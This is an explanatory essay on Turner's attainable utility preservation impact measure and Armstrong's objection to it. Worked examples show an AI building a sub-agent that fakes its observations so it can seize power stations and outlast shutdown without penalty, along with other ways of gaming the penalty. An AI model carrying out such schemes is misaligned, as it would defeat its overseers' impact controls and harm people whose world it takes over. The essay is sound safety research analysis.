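# Armstrong's wireheading objection to attainable utility preservation

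## How attainable utility preservation measures impact

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for keeping an AI agent from causing large side effects while it carries out a task. It penalizes the agent whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue a wide range of other goals. Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed it in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). Soon afterwards, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected on the forum LessWrong that an agent could reshape the world with almost no penalty by building a second agent that keeps the first one's observations as they would have been otherwise. Turner replied that an additional rule in the proposal already blocked such plans, but Armstrong doubted that it did.

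### Why Turner measured abilities

Designers usually give an agent a primary goal that covers only a small part of what they care about. The goal "make paperclips" leaves out the vases, the wiring and the people nearby, and an agent that pursues it hard enough will damage or harm any of them for a slightly better score. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function contains a mistake. The designers can correct the reward function immediately, but that doesn't repair the equipment. To limit such damage, designers can use an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes the world. They subtract this score from what the agent is trying to maximise. If the measure works, an agent with the wrong goal will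 still do some harm, but it will be minor.

Earlier proposals mostly compared states of the world. In 2017, Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested penalising changes in features of the state, and Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had proposed a penalty for losing the ability to reach states. Turner came to think that "effects on the world" was the wrong place to start. Counting effects requires choosing how to describe the world, and neither particle positions nor a list of objects matches what people mean by a big change. It also creates odd incentives. An agent penalised for every effect it can detect gains by stopping other people from doing things, while an agent penalised only for its own effects gains by getting other people to cause them.

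Turner defined impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip leaves nearly every other project as feasible as before, whereas turning the planet into paperclips makes most of them impossible. An agent that acquires a great deal of money, energy or computing power becomes better at achieving almost any goal, and AUP penalises that gain just as it penalises a loss.

### The 2018 formula

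At each time step *t*, the agent selects an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$. A history is a sequence of actions and observations, and $h_{<t}$ is the history before step *t*. One of the actions is the null action ∅, which means doing nothing. The agent also has a model *p*, which gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the action it takes.

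A utility function *u* assigns each history a number from 0 to 1. The agent's own utility function, $u_A$, expresses its primary goal. The penalty tracks the attainability of auxiliary goals. In the ideal version, these are all the utility functions that a computer program could calculate, a set written $\mathcal{U}$. Each of them gives 0 to a blank history, and an agent receives only blanks once someone has switched it off, so a deactivated agent can achieve nothing on any goal.

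The attainable utility of *u* after an action is the score the agent could expect on *u* if it pursued *u* as well as possible from then on:

$$Q_u(h_{<t}a_t) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u(h_{t:t+m})\ \big|\ h_{<t}a_t,\ \pi\,\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that picks each later action based on everything the agent has seen so far, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible observations, weighted by their probabilities under *p*. The agent takes $a_t$, receives an observation, picks the next action that is best for *u*, receives another observation, and so on for *m* further steps. Then *u* scores that stretch of history, $h_{t:t+m}$. Turner compares utility to the money a person has, and attainable utility to the additional money that person could make within a year by trying as hard as possible.

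The penalty for an action adds up the changes in attainable utility across all the auxiliary goals. With the notation for waiting left out, it is

$$\text{Penalty}(a) = \sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}} 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\bigl|\,Q_u(\varnothing) - Q_u(a)\,\bigr|$$

Here $\ell(u)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest description of *u*. Each extra bit halves a goal's weight, so simple goals dominate the sum. Under the usual coding schemes, the weights add to at most 1, which keeps the penalty between 0 and 1. The absolute value makes gains and losses of the same size count equally.

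The full version adds a delay. To calculate the penalty for one action in a plan, the agent compares two futures. In one, it follows the plan up to and including that action, then does nothing for the rest of the plan's duration. In the other, it stops just before the action. It compares attainable utilities only at the end of the wait, so that slow consequences have time to appear. Some effects, such as a temporary self-improvement, fade during the wait, so Turner also computes an immediate penalty and suggests using the larger of the two.

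A raw penalty of, say, 0.003 means little by itself. Turner's solution was to give the agent a small device that makes one paperclip on command, and to use the penalty of pressing that button as the unit, called ImpactUnit. The designer then chooses a whole number *N*, the agent's budget in such units. The agent maximises its primary utility minus the scaled penalties of all the actions in its plan:

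$$u'_A(h) = u_A(h) - \sum_{k}\frac{\text{Penalty}(a_{t+k})}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}$$

A scaled penalty above 1 rules an action out, whatever the primary goal. $u_A$ can contribute at most 1, so any plan containing such an action has a net score below zero, while doing nothing carries no penalty and scores at least zero on $u_A$. With *N* = 10 and an ImpactUnit of 0.001, for instance, this excludes every action with a raw penalty above 0.01. Turner also uses the bound to forbid specific actions, by assigning them a penalty of 1.01. One such action is inflating ImpactUnit, which would lower the scaled penalty of every other action.

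Turner proposed starting with a very small budget, *N*, and raising it slowly until the agent becomes useful. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Turner was less hopeful about this for very capable systems, because competing developers would each be tempted to raise the budget a little further. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, lists the lack of a principled way to set the penalty's strength as a limitation of the original method. One commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful, and pointed out that a measure that gave every action a penalty of 1.01 would satisfy nearly all of Turner's criteria for a good one. Armstrong's objection concerns the opposite failure, in which the penalty is too small.

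### The paint and the closet

Turner illustrates the arithmetic with an agent in a small grid. It can do nothing, knock over a bucket so that paint covers the square to its right, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its primary goal is to have paint on that square. Four auxiliary goals, each with weight 1/4, replace the infinite set: paint, no paint, being in the closet, and being outside it. *N* is 1 and ImpactUnit is 0.5.

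| | Do nothing (∅) | Paint | Enter closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable: paint | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attainable: no paint | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attainable: in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable: outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score on the primary goal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Net score | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

Painting destroys one option out of four, so its penalty is 1/4. Dividing by 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1/2, and the net score is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Entering the closet destroys two options, because the agent can't get back out or reach the bucket. Its scaled penalty is 1 and it earns no reward, so its net score is −1. The agent therefore paints the square and then stops. The attainable utility of "paint" is the same after painting as after doing nothing, since the agent could have painted the square later. The penalty for painting comes from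 losing the possibility of an unpainted square.

A second example from Turner shows why the penalty also counts gains. The agent stands in a row of three squares, with one auxiliary goal for being in each, and believes that a human is 95% likely to switch it off. If it does nothing and is switched off, its attainable utility falls to 0 on all three goals. If it disables the switch, all three stay at 1. Disabling the switch has a penalty of 0.95, or 1.9 after scaling, which no primary goal can outweigh. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize this action.

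### What the penalty can register

The paint example treats the four goals as facts about the grid, which is harmless as long as the agent's observations of the grid are correct. Armstrong's objection relies on a difference between this example and the formal definition, in which the utility functions in $\mathcal{U}$ take histories of actions and observations as input. These functions depend on the state of the world only through what the agent does and sees, so a goal such as "there are many trees" can enter the sum only as something like "the agent's observations indicate many trees".

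In the discussion of Turner's proposal, one participant illustrated the gap with an online game of Go against a friend. Suppose that before the first move, the agent secretly replaces the friend with a simple Go program, while leaving the friend's name on the screen. The agent has nearly destroyed its ability to beat the friend. But a utility function that scores only the later screens assigns the same value to beating the program as to beating the friend, so the penalty barely changes. Turner answered that such a utility function never depended on who the opponent was, and that one that did would reflect the swap. The participant replied that a function could use the name on the screen to identify the opponent and still miss the swap, because the swap made the name unreliable. The reply seems right for goals that depend only on what the agent sees after the swap.

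Attainable utility is also hypothetical, which matters for the objection. $Q_u$ is what the agent could score on *u* if it dropped its primary goal at that moment and worked for *u* instead, but the agent actually keeps pursuing $u_A$. The penalty therefore tracks the agent's options and has no separate term for what happens to the world or for what people can still do.

Turner knew that the agent's own abilities were a stand-in for human abilities, which are what people want to protect but are hard to formalise. Filan raised this on AXRP, saying that when a robot breaks a vase, the loss seems to be that the owner can no longer use it, not that the robot can't. Turner replied that the robot's range of actions is much easier to specify. Turner added that if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do what they really want, there is a limit to how much they can lose. That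 holds only if the robot's attainable utility is a reasonable measure of theirs, which Turner granted is not always the case.

The measure sums over every computable goal, most of which are meaningless to anyone. Turner conjectured that the sum still tracks something important because nearly all the goals depend on the agent's power, so their content hardly matters. An agent that seizes a power station becomes better able to produce almost any sequence of observations, so its attainable utilities rise together. This is plausible in ordinary cases, but it requires that a large gain in influence over the world also increases what the agent itself could bring about.

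### "No free attainable utility"

Turner supported the penalty with a theorem. If an action changes the attainable utility of the agent's primary goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes the attainable utility of at least one other goal. Turner concluded that the penalty "cannot be skirted".

The theorem is true, but it does not distinguish large impacts from small ones. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* found Turner's proof unclear, because an action that makes one favourable observation more likely may make unfavourable ones more likely too. The commenter's simpler proof uses the utility function that equals 1 for every history in which the agent takes action *a* at this point, and 0 for every history in which it takes ∅. The attainable utility of this function differs between *a* and ∅. The theorem therefore holds for any action other than ∅, including one with no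 effect on anything.

The theorem also doesn't set a minimum penalty. It guarantees that some goal's attainable utility changes, but the change may be small, and if the goal takes a long description, the factor $2^{-\ell(u)}$ further reduces its contribution to the penalty. The theorem compares attainable utilities at the moment of acting, while the penalty compares them after a wait. By then, the action may no longer affect the attainable utility of a goal that depends only on the most recent action. Turner's intent can fairly be summarized as always imposing some penalty, but that penalty can be close to zero even for an action that transforms the world.

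### Two uses of "wireheading"

Armstrong called the problem wireheading, a word that usually means something slightly different. It comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. In AI it normally refers to an agent that corrupts its own reward signal. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, using the grades the models gave their own work as the reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05.

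*Defining AI wireheading* gives Armstrong's later, broader definition. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards some goal, it "manipulates some narrow measurement channel" that was supposed to measure that goal and no longer does so afterwards. The channel need not carry the agent's reward. In the case against AUP, the goal is low impact, and the channel is the set of observations from which the agent works out its attainable utilities. The agent still pursues its primary goal. If it wants paperclips, it makes real ones in enormous numbers, and it interferes only with the measurement of everything else it changes along the way.

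## Armstrong's argument that a sub-agent can hide its effects from the penalty

Armstrong's argument concerns the agent's first action. Besides the null action ∅, the agent has two special actions. One, $a_{\text{null}}$, has no effect and differs from ∅ only in name. The other, $a_{\text{subA}}$, creates a sub-agent, a second machine that acts on the agent's behalf, but only if the agent takes it on the first turn. Taking $a_{\text{subA}}$ on any later turn has no effect.

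The sub-agent controls what the agent observes, so that every future observation is exactly as probable as if the agent had started with ∅. Otherwise it maximises $u_A$, the agent's primary goal, with no limit on how much of the world it uses. Armstrong argued that AUP penalises creating this sub-agent about as much as it penalises $a_{\text{null}}$, even though creating it is about as disruptive as an action can be and $a_{\text{null}}$ is as harmless as possible.

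### What the sub-agent has to imitate

Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do, so to keep it unchanged, the sub-agent has to respond to whatever the agent might try. Playing the agent a recording of an undisturbed world wouldn't be enough. Suppose the primary goal is to make paperclips and the sub-agent has replaced the nearby forest with factories. If the agent planted seeds, the sub-agent would have to show it seedlings as often as they would have come up without the factories.

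The sub-agent never has to carry out most of this simulation of the world. The agent does nothing after the first turn, so the sub-agent only has to produce what an idle agent would see. For any other action, the agent's model *p* only has to predict that the sub-agent would respond correctly. A machine that can take over the world may well be able to do so.

The sub-agent also gets around AUP's protection of the off switch. AUP heavily penalises disabling the switch, but an agent with a sub-agent can leave it alone. People switch the agent off with the same probability as before, and its attainable utilities fall to zero as they would have anyway, but the sub-agent carries on making paperclips. In Armstrong's scenario, AUP penalises creating a powerful successor less than becoming one, whereas Turner had expected the two penalties to be about equal.

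Turner's proposal had already described a similar device called "observational wireheading", which Turner credited to Daniel Demski. That device detects which goal the agent is pursuing and displays observations to match. Armstrong's sub-agent doesn't need to detect the goal, because it can preserve the attainable utility of every observation-based goal at once by reproducing the observations that would have occurred anyway. Turner relied on an additional rule, intent verification, to exclude both.

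### A numerical example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the agent could gain from the trick. Let *N* be 1 and ImpactUnit 0.5, with four auxiliary goals of weight 1/4 each. If the agent does nothing, its attainable utility is 0.4 for each auxiliary goal. On the first turn only, it can seize a power station and several factories. This would give it 0.9 on the primary goal and, if done openly, raise all four attainable utilities to 0.9.

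| | Do nothing (∅) | Open power grab | Power grab by sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attainable utility | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score on the primary goal | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Net score | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

AUP works as intended against the open power grab, which scores worse than doing nothing, but the sub-agent does the same damage without incurring a penalty.

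The imitation doesn't have to be perfect. If the four values drift by an average of *x*, the net score is 0.9 − 2*x*, which stays above zero until *x* reaches 0.45. Suppose the agent could instead make a few paperclips with ordinary tools, for a primary score of 0.3 and a raw penalty of 0.05. That plan has a net score of 0.2, and the sub-agent beats it if the drift is below 0.35. A smaller ImpactUnit requires a closer imitation. At 0.01, a drift of 0.009 makes the sub-agent no better than doing nothing.

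The result also depends on Armstrong's assumption that a single action produces the finished sub-agent. Suppose it takes two actions. After the first, the agent owns a powerful machine that it could still direct towards any goal, so the four values rise to 0.9. The second action commits the machine to the imitation, and the values fall back to 0.4. AUP penalises each action separately, so the fall doesn't cancel the rise. Each action has a scaled penalty of 1.0, and the plan's net score is 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1. To avoid these penalties, the agent must build the sub-agent so that the half-finished machine is never useful for the other goals. In a later post, *Appendix*, Armstrong described a grid world where that is possible.

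### The symmetry proof

The example assumes that the penalty for $a_{\text{subA}}$ is zero. Armstrong's proof covers all computable goals, including those that depend on the agent's own actions. These goals are a problem for the sub-agent, because it controls the observations but can't change the fact that the agent's first action was $a_{\text{subA}}$. The value of a goal such as "the first action was not $a_{\text{subA}}$" drops from 1 to 0 whatever the agent sees afterwards.

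Armstrong deals with this by pairing utility functions. Let σ be the map that swaps $a_{\text{subA}}$ with $a_{\text{null}}$ when either is the first action in a history, and leaves all other histories unchanged. Each utility function *u* then has a partner σ(*u*), which gives each history the value that *u* gives it after σ is applied. For instance, the partner of "the first action was not $a_{\text{subA}}$" is "the first action was not $a_{\text{null}}$".

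Future observations have the same probabilities after either action. Whatever the agent could score on *u* after $a_{\text{subA}}$, it could therefore score on σ(*u*) after $a_{\text{null}}$ by behaving in the same way. In a shortened notation that leaves out the waiting period,

$$Q_u(a_{\text{subA}}) = Q_{\sigma(u)}(a_{\text{null}}), \qquad Q_u(\varnothing) = Q_{\sigma(u)}(\varnothing)$$

The second equation holds because σ doesn't alter histories that begin with ∅. Together they give

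$$\bigl|Q_u(\varnothing)-Q_u(a_{\text{subA}})\bigr| = \bigl|Q_{\sigma(u)}(\varnothing)-Q_{\sigma(u)}(a_{\text{null}})\bigr|$$

So every change that contributes to the penalty for $a_{\text{subA}}$ also contributes to the penalty for $a_{\text{null}}$, but under the partner goal. Only the weights can differ, and they depend on description length. One short extra instruction turns a program for *u* into a program for σ(*u*), so Armstrong took the lengths, and therefore the penalties, to be about equal.

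Armstrong didn't put a number on "about equal", but a bound is easy to derive. Suppose the description lengths of a goal and its partner never differ by more than *c* bits. Each weight in one sum is then at most $2^c$ times its counterpart in the other, so

$$2^{-c}\,\text{Penalty}(a_{\text{null}}) \le \text{Penalty}(a_{\text{subA}}) \le 2^{c}\,\text{Penalty}(a_{\text{null}})$$

With *c* = 1, the penalties agree within a factor of 2. With *c* = 10 the factor is 1,024, and with *c* = 20 it is over a million. Values of 10 or 20 are plausible because the extra instruction has to name two actions, which takes several bits each if the agent has many to choose from. The symmetry alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the penalties are close. The bound is pessimistic, though, because a goal that treats the two actions alike is its own partner and has the same weight in both sums. Only goals that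 distinguish between the two actions can make the penalties differ.

Turner's exact definitions make the result stronger. In the full version of AUP, $Q_u$ scores only the history from the end of the wait onwards, which excludes the first action. The agent's prospects from that point are the same whether it began with ∅, $a_{\text{null}}$ or $a_{\text{subA}}$, so every difference is zero and building the sub-agent has no penalty. The symmetry is needed only for a version of AUP that also scores the first action, where even $a_{\text{null}}$ has some penalty because it isn't ∅. A designer could set the budget low enough to forbid $a_{\text{null}}$, but other actions have a similar added penalty, so the agent would probably end up doing nothing.

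### The "slight cheat"

Armstrong admitted to "a slight cheat" in the definition of $a_{\text{subA}}$. The primary goal $u_A$ is also a function of histories. If $u_A$ counted the paperclips the agent sees, the agent would have no reason to build the sub-agent, since it would see no more paperclips than before. The argument works only if $u_A$ depends on the paperclips that actually exist.

Armstrong's solution was to define $u_A$ as the agent's best guess about the number of paperclips in the world. The agent's history includes the action $a_{\text{subA}}$, and the agent knows what that action does, so its guess is enormous even if it never sees a paperclip.

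The same construction applies to auxiliary goals. The set of all computable utility functions includes "the agent's best guess about the number of trees", and if this function scores the whole history, $a_{\text{subA}}$ drastically lowers its value. The penalty still fails to separate the two actions, because the set also includes a partner function that treats $a_{\text{null}}$ as the action that cleared the forest and $a_{\text{subA}}$ as harmless. The partner describes the world wrongly, but its description is nearly as short as the original's, so the penalty for $a_{\text{null}}$'s imaginary destruction is nearly as large as the penalty for $a_{\text{subA}}$'s real destruction. Armstrong argued that this happens because σ preserves the length of a goal's description but not its connection to impact on the world.

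Turner's formula adds a further difficulty because it scores the primary goal, $u_A$, on the whole plan, including the first action, but scores the auxiliary goals only on what comes after the wait. As a result, only the primary goal's score can reflect the sub-agent.

### Choosing the auxiliary goals

The obvious fix is to discard the nonsensical partners and keep only auxiliary goals that track the world. The penalty would then be almost zero for $a_{\text{null}}$ and large for building the sub-agent, since the agent would know that it could no longer do much for the trees or the people nearby. Armstrong agreed that this would work, but someone would have to choose the goals, and he thought that this would turn AUP into something close to an older proposal called twenty billion questions. Turner had wanted a measure that needed neither a list of things to protect nor a particular way of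 describing the world. Summing over all computable goals would avoid the list, but the penalty would then miss the sub-agent.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compared the world in which someone turns the AI on with the world in which nobody does. To make the second world a real possibility, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. *X* is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬*X* is its complement. The AI maximises $u - \mu R$, where *u* represents its task, *R* measures its impact and μ sets how much impact matters.

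Turning on an AI changes the position of countless particles, so a comparison in full detail would make every AI look dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world by a very long list of varied facts. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on the whole list. Writing $V_w$ for the values in world *w*, one version of the penalty is

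$$R = \max_w \bigl|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\bigr|$$

*R* is the largest change that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any one combination of values. If the list contained only "the stock exchange closes higher today", and the AI's presence raised its probability from 50% to 52%, *R* would be 0.02.

The maximum seems a poor choice for a long list, because each complete combination of billions of facts is extremely improbable with or without the AI. An AI could change many of the facts and still leave *R* near zero, as long as the probability remained spread over a huge number of combinations. Summing the differences over all combinations would avoid this, and Armstrong and Levinstein presented the maximum as only one option.

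They expected to need millions if not billions of facts, because the list is supposed to be so varied that an AI can't gain much power without changing some of them. The definitions can be rough. For example, "closing numbers of the stock exchange" could mean the output of a particular wire. The designers have to leave out facts tied too closely to the AI, such as its electricity consumption.

A powerful enough sub-agent could defeat this measure too. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and set every listed fact to the value it wanted, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gets that far. But the sub-agent would have more to fake. *Defining AI wireheading* says that in a case of wireheading, the measuring system is much smaller than the thing it measures. One agent's observations fit that description much better than billions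 of facts scattered from Dhaka to Io do. An agent that left all those facts undisturbed would have left much of the world undisturbed.

The same paper also proposes a method even closer to the repaired AUP. The method is to collect a large set of utility functions, broad enough to include whatever humans might care about, and check that the AI's presence barely changes the expected value of any of them. AUP would still differ because it considers how well the agent could achieve each goal if it tried, rather than how well the goal is likely to be satisfied.

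How much AUP would lose by depending on a list is debatable. In *Appendix*, Armstrong was unenthusiastic about his own impact measures, which worked only in narrow circumstances and needed tricks to produce anything useful. On the other hand, the ideal Turner would give up may be unattainable anyway. Krakovna said in another episode of the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, and credited the point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. However, a list of facts needn't be a list of things people value. Few people care about the exact air pressure in Dhaka, which is on the list only because a large disturbance might change it.

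Turner denied that a rich set of auxiliary goals has to resemble twenty billion questions. In the discussion of *Appendix*, he gave the example of all reward functions that are weighted sums of the pixels in the agent's camera image. That set is large, but defining it doesn't require listing any facts. This answers the complaint about lists, but it doesn't help against the 2018 sub-agent, which leaves the probability of every camera image unchanged.

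### The scrambler

Armstrong also raised a lesser objection, that AUP can give a harmless action a large penalty. In his example, a device called a scrambler sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and is off at first. The action $a_{\text{scram}}$ turns it on, after which it replaces each action the agent chooses with another, according to a fixed rule the agent knows.

The rule numbers the actions from 0, with ∅ as number 0, and shifts the chosen number by an amount that depends on the history so far. Suppose there are five actions, numbered 0 to 4, and the current shift is 3. If the agent chooses ∅, the environment receives action 3. To make the environment receive ∅, the agent chooses action 2, because 2 + 3 = 5, which wraps round to 0. The agent can still do everything it could before, including doing nothing. Armstrong compared the change to translating the agent's actions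 into another language.

The penalty is nevertheless typically huge because of the waiting period. To evaluate $a_{\text{scram}}$, AUP assumes that the agent turns the scrambler on and then repeatedly chooses ∅. The scrambler turns each ∅ into some arbitrary action, so by the end of the wait, the robot's attainable utilities may be very different from those of a robot that stood still. Armstrong worried that an agent might combine a harmful action with one that prevents or undoes such a false alarm, and so make the harmful action look moderate.

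Turner replied that the large penalty was correct. AUP gives the no-op action ∅ a special status, and the scrambler stops the agent from carrying out its programmed plan of doing nothing. A scrambler that rearranged only the other actions would have a penalty of about zero. The large penalty seems right for a real robot, since a machine that flails whenever its controller is idle is dangerous even if a clever controller could compensate.

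Armstrong accepted the point but still thought it suggested that AUP was measuring something subtly different from impact. He no longer expected the scrambler to cause bad behaviour, except perhaps if someone blackmailed the agent by offering to keep the scrambler off in return for a favour.

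## Turner's answer by intent verification, and the simpler penalty of 2019

*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several tactics for gaming the penalty, and Turner regarded Armstrong's sub-agent as a case of one of them, observational wireheading. Others include delaying an impact until after the agent's planning period, setting up early events that will offset a later penalty, and hiding a plan so that people don't react to it. Turner expected more tactics to turn up and so proposed intent verification as a general rule against all of them.

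An agent that cared only about its primary goal would have no penalty to avoid, so it would have no reason to use these tactics. If it wanted paperclips, it might mine iron, build a factory or even build a helper, but it wouldn't build a device to feed itself false observations. Intent verification therefore checks whether each action helps the primary goal.

### Small steps and large actions

Turner's preferred version assumes that the agent acts in very small steps. It uses the score that the agent could reach on its primary goal by the end of its operating period, or epoch, which might last 100 years:

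$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h_{<t}a_t) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_A(h_{1:T})\ \big|\ h_{<t}a_t,\ \pi\,\bigr]$$

*T* is the last step of the epoch. The maximum assumes that after this action the agent pursues $u_A$ as well as possible and ignores the impact penalty. An action passes only if its value is strictly higher than that of ∅. Turner gives any other action a penalty of 1.01 to forbid it.

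Suppose an unrestricted paperclip maximiser could reach a score of 0.900 if it did nothing now and started work on the next step. Adding a machine to a factory now raises that to 0.901, so the action passes the test. Putting a screen in front of the agent's own camera instead leaves the score at 0.900 or lowers it, so the action fails. The test ignores the auxiliary goals, so it doesn't matter how well the screen hides other changes. The agent's own model includes what the screen does and predicts that it will make no paperclips.

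Intent verification blocks a trick that a commenter described under the original post. An agent that needs 100 steps to seize control first builds a device that monitors it. If the agent takes those steps without choosing ∅, the device delays it by one step at the end. The agent therefore gains control at the same time whether it pauses once or not at all, so no step of the takeover changes any attainable utility. Turner agreed that this would defeat the immediate penalty, but not the penalty calculated after a wait. Intent verification forbids building the device because a pure $u_A$-maximiser would gain nothing from being slowed down.

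A large action, such as "go to the store and buy food", could combine useful work with a trick. For agents with large actions, Turner suggested a stricter rule under which the agent may only do nothing or do what a pure $u_A$-maximiser would do. The agent follows the maximiser's plan until the next action would have too much impact.

Armstrong's $a_{\text{subA}}$ is a large action, since it creates a finished sub-agent in one turn. It would easily pass the small-step test, because it leads to far more paperclips than doing nothing and the opportunity disappears after the first turn. Turner therefore applied the stricter rule. Taking over the world directly would be slightly better for $u_A$, because giving the sub-agent control over observations uses resources. The rule therefore forbids creating the sub-agent, and the ordinary penalty stops the direct takeover.

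In the earlier power station example, suppose that controlling the observations lowers the sub-agent's primary score from 0.9 to 0.89. The agent may then choose only between the open power grab, with a net score of −0.1, and doing nothing, with a net score of 0, so it does nothing. It can't make a few paperclips with ordinary tools either, because a primary score of 0.3 is far from the best available. The rule also works only if there is a better way to take over, which Armstrong's setup doesn't require. If the sub-agent is the best available action for $u_A$, the rule allows it.

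Turner thought that such large actions made little sense as a model of an agent, and the discussion with Armstrong turned to small steps.

### The paperclip machine

Armstrong asked how the rule would distinguish a genuinely low-impact plan from one that uses the sub-agent, since both sacrifice some of the primary goal to reduce the penalty. For example, a coffee-making robot that steers around a baby takes slightly longer to make the coffee. Armstrong argued that any plan short of the best one for $u_A$ contains such sacrifices if examined in enough detail, so the rule would reject the genuinely low-impact plan along with the one that uses the sub-agent.

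A commenter pointed out that intent verification compares each action with doing nothing, rather than with the best plan. Turner made the same point in reply to Armstrong, saying that making one paperclip is worse than making a million but better than making none. Turner expected some low-impact plans to exist in which every step passed verification, although how many was an open question.

Armstrong answered with an imaginary paperclip machine. When the agent orders one paperclip, the machine asks whether the agent is sure it doesn't want more, and the agent confirms. Confirming is a bad move for getting paperclips. Armstrong contrasted this machine with one that asks whether the agent is sure it doesn't want to be wireheaded to avoid the penalty. He admitted that the examples were a bit silly, but thought they showed that any restrained plan could be broken down until it contained a harmful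 step.

Whether the confirmation fails depends on what the agent could do afterwards. If the machine accepts only one order, an agent that does nothing when asked to confirm can still change the order to a million on the next step, so doing nothing is worth almost a million paperclips under Turner's definition. Confirming is worth only one, so it fails. If the machine accepts further orders, the agent can confirm and still order a million later, so confirming adds one paperclip and passes. Armstrong's argument therefore works for restraint that the agent can't reverse. Even then, the rule still stops the agent from building the sub-agent, although rejecting both plans makes the agent useless.

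Armstrong suggested continuing by Skype or private message, and Turner agreed. The thread records no resolution.

### How much useful work the rule allows

Another commenter argued that the rule would block most ordinary work, because it assumes that the agent will pursue $u_A$ without restraint after the current step. Suppose 110 steps remain, and the agent could seize a network of factories in 10 steps and then make 1,000 paperclips per step. If it does nothing now and then seizes the network, it makes 99,000 paperclips. If it instead spends this step on the first of five stages of making a paperclip by hand, its best continuation is to abandon that paperclip and seize the network, which also yields 99,000. The first stage therefore fails the rule because it adds nothing. Only the fifth stage, which finishes a paperclip, would pass, but the agent can't reach it because the rule blocks the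 earlier stages. The first step of seizing the network does pass, since it leads to 100,000 paperclips, so only the impact penalty could prevent it.

Turner accepted that the rule could block harmless actions, but considered this the easier problem, because designers could gradually relax a rule that already stopped harmful plans. A commenter replied that even if a measure blocks every harmful plan, all the difficulty may still lie in making it lenient enough. This seems right. In the factory example, the rule would have to accept the first stage of a handmade paperclip but reject steps that serve only to avoid the penalty, even though neither adds anything by the rule's test.

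The rule can also make an agent wait. A commenter asked about an agent that fully understands a deterministic world and could carry out its best plan at any time. Acting now would be no better than acting later, so the agent would have to wait until the last moment at which the plan still worked. Turner first doubted that this would happen in general, then agreed that it would in such worlds, but didn't expect them to be common. Turner's own paint example is similar. If all that matters is whether the square is painted at the end, painting now is no better than painting later, and the agent may paint only on the final step. In an uncertain world, the risk that the bucket will disappear could justify painting earlier.

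### Whether the trick is a separate step

Building a sub-agent passes intent verification whenever the sub-agent is good at pursuing $u_A$. The rule stops the sub-agent only if controlling the agent's observations requires at least one step that doesn't advance $u_A$. Turner expected that such a step would be required.

This is plausible for a sub-agent made of separate parts, such as a factory controller and a device that produces false camera images. It is less clear if one component both coordinates the factories and sends the false images to the agent. A version without the image function might be cheaper and better for making paperclips, but the small-step rule compares the component with doing nothing, and installing it is better than that. The comparison Turner used to defend gentle plans therefore also allows a trick that comes with some useful work.

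In the discussion of the original proposal, a commenter raised a similar problem: an agent could get a sub-agent past intent verification by making it slightly helpful. Turner replied that building it would involve wasted steps, such as instructing the sub-agent not to help too much. The commenter answered that the agent could instead instruct it to do one slightly helpful thing, which would help more than doing nothing and produce the same result. Turner conceded that whether suitable small steps exist was an open question, and suggested that a trick would probably help the goal less than the most helpful action. But requiring the most helpful action would bring back the stricter rule, which also excludes modest plans.

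### The 2019 penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave a simpler version of AUP, in which the agent knows the current state *s* of its world. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Instead of using all computable utility functions, the designer supplies a finite set of *n* auxiliary reward functions, $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The penalty is

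$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward that the agent could expect from $R_i$ if it took action *a* and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The agent maximises

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{C(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a), \qquad C(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

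*R* is the primary reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The divisor $C(s)$ is the total reward attainable after doing nothing. It replaces ImpactUnit, although a designer can still divide by the penalty of a mild action instead.

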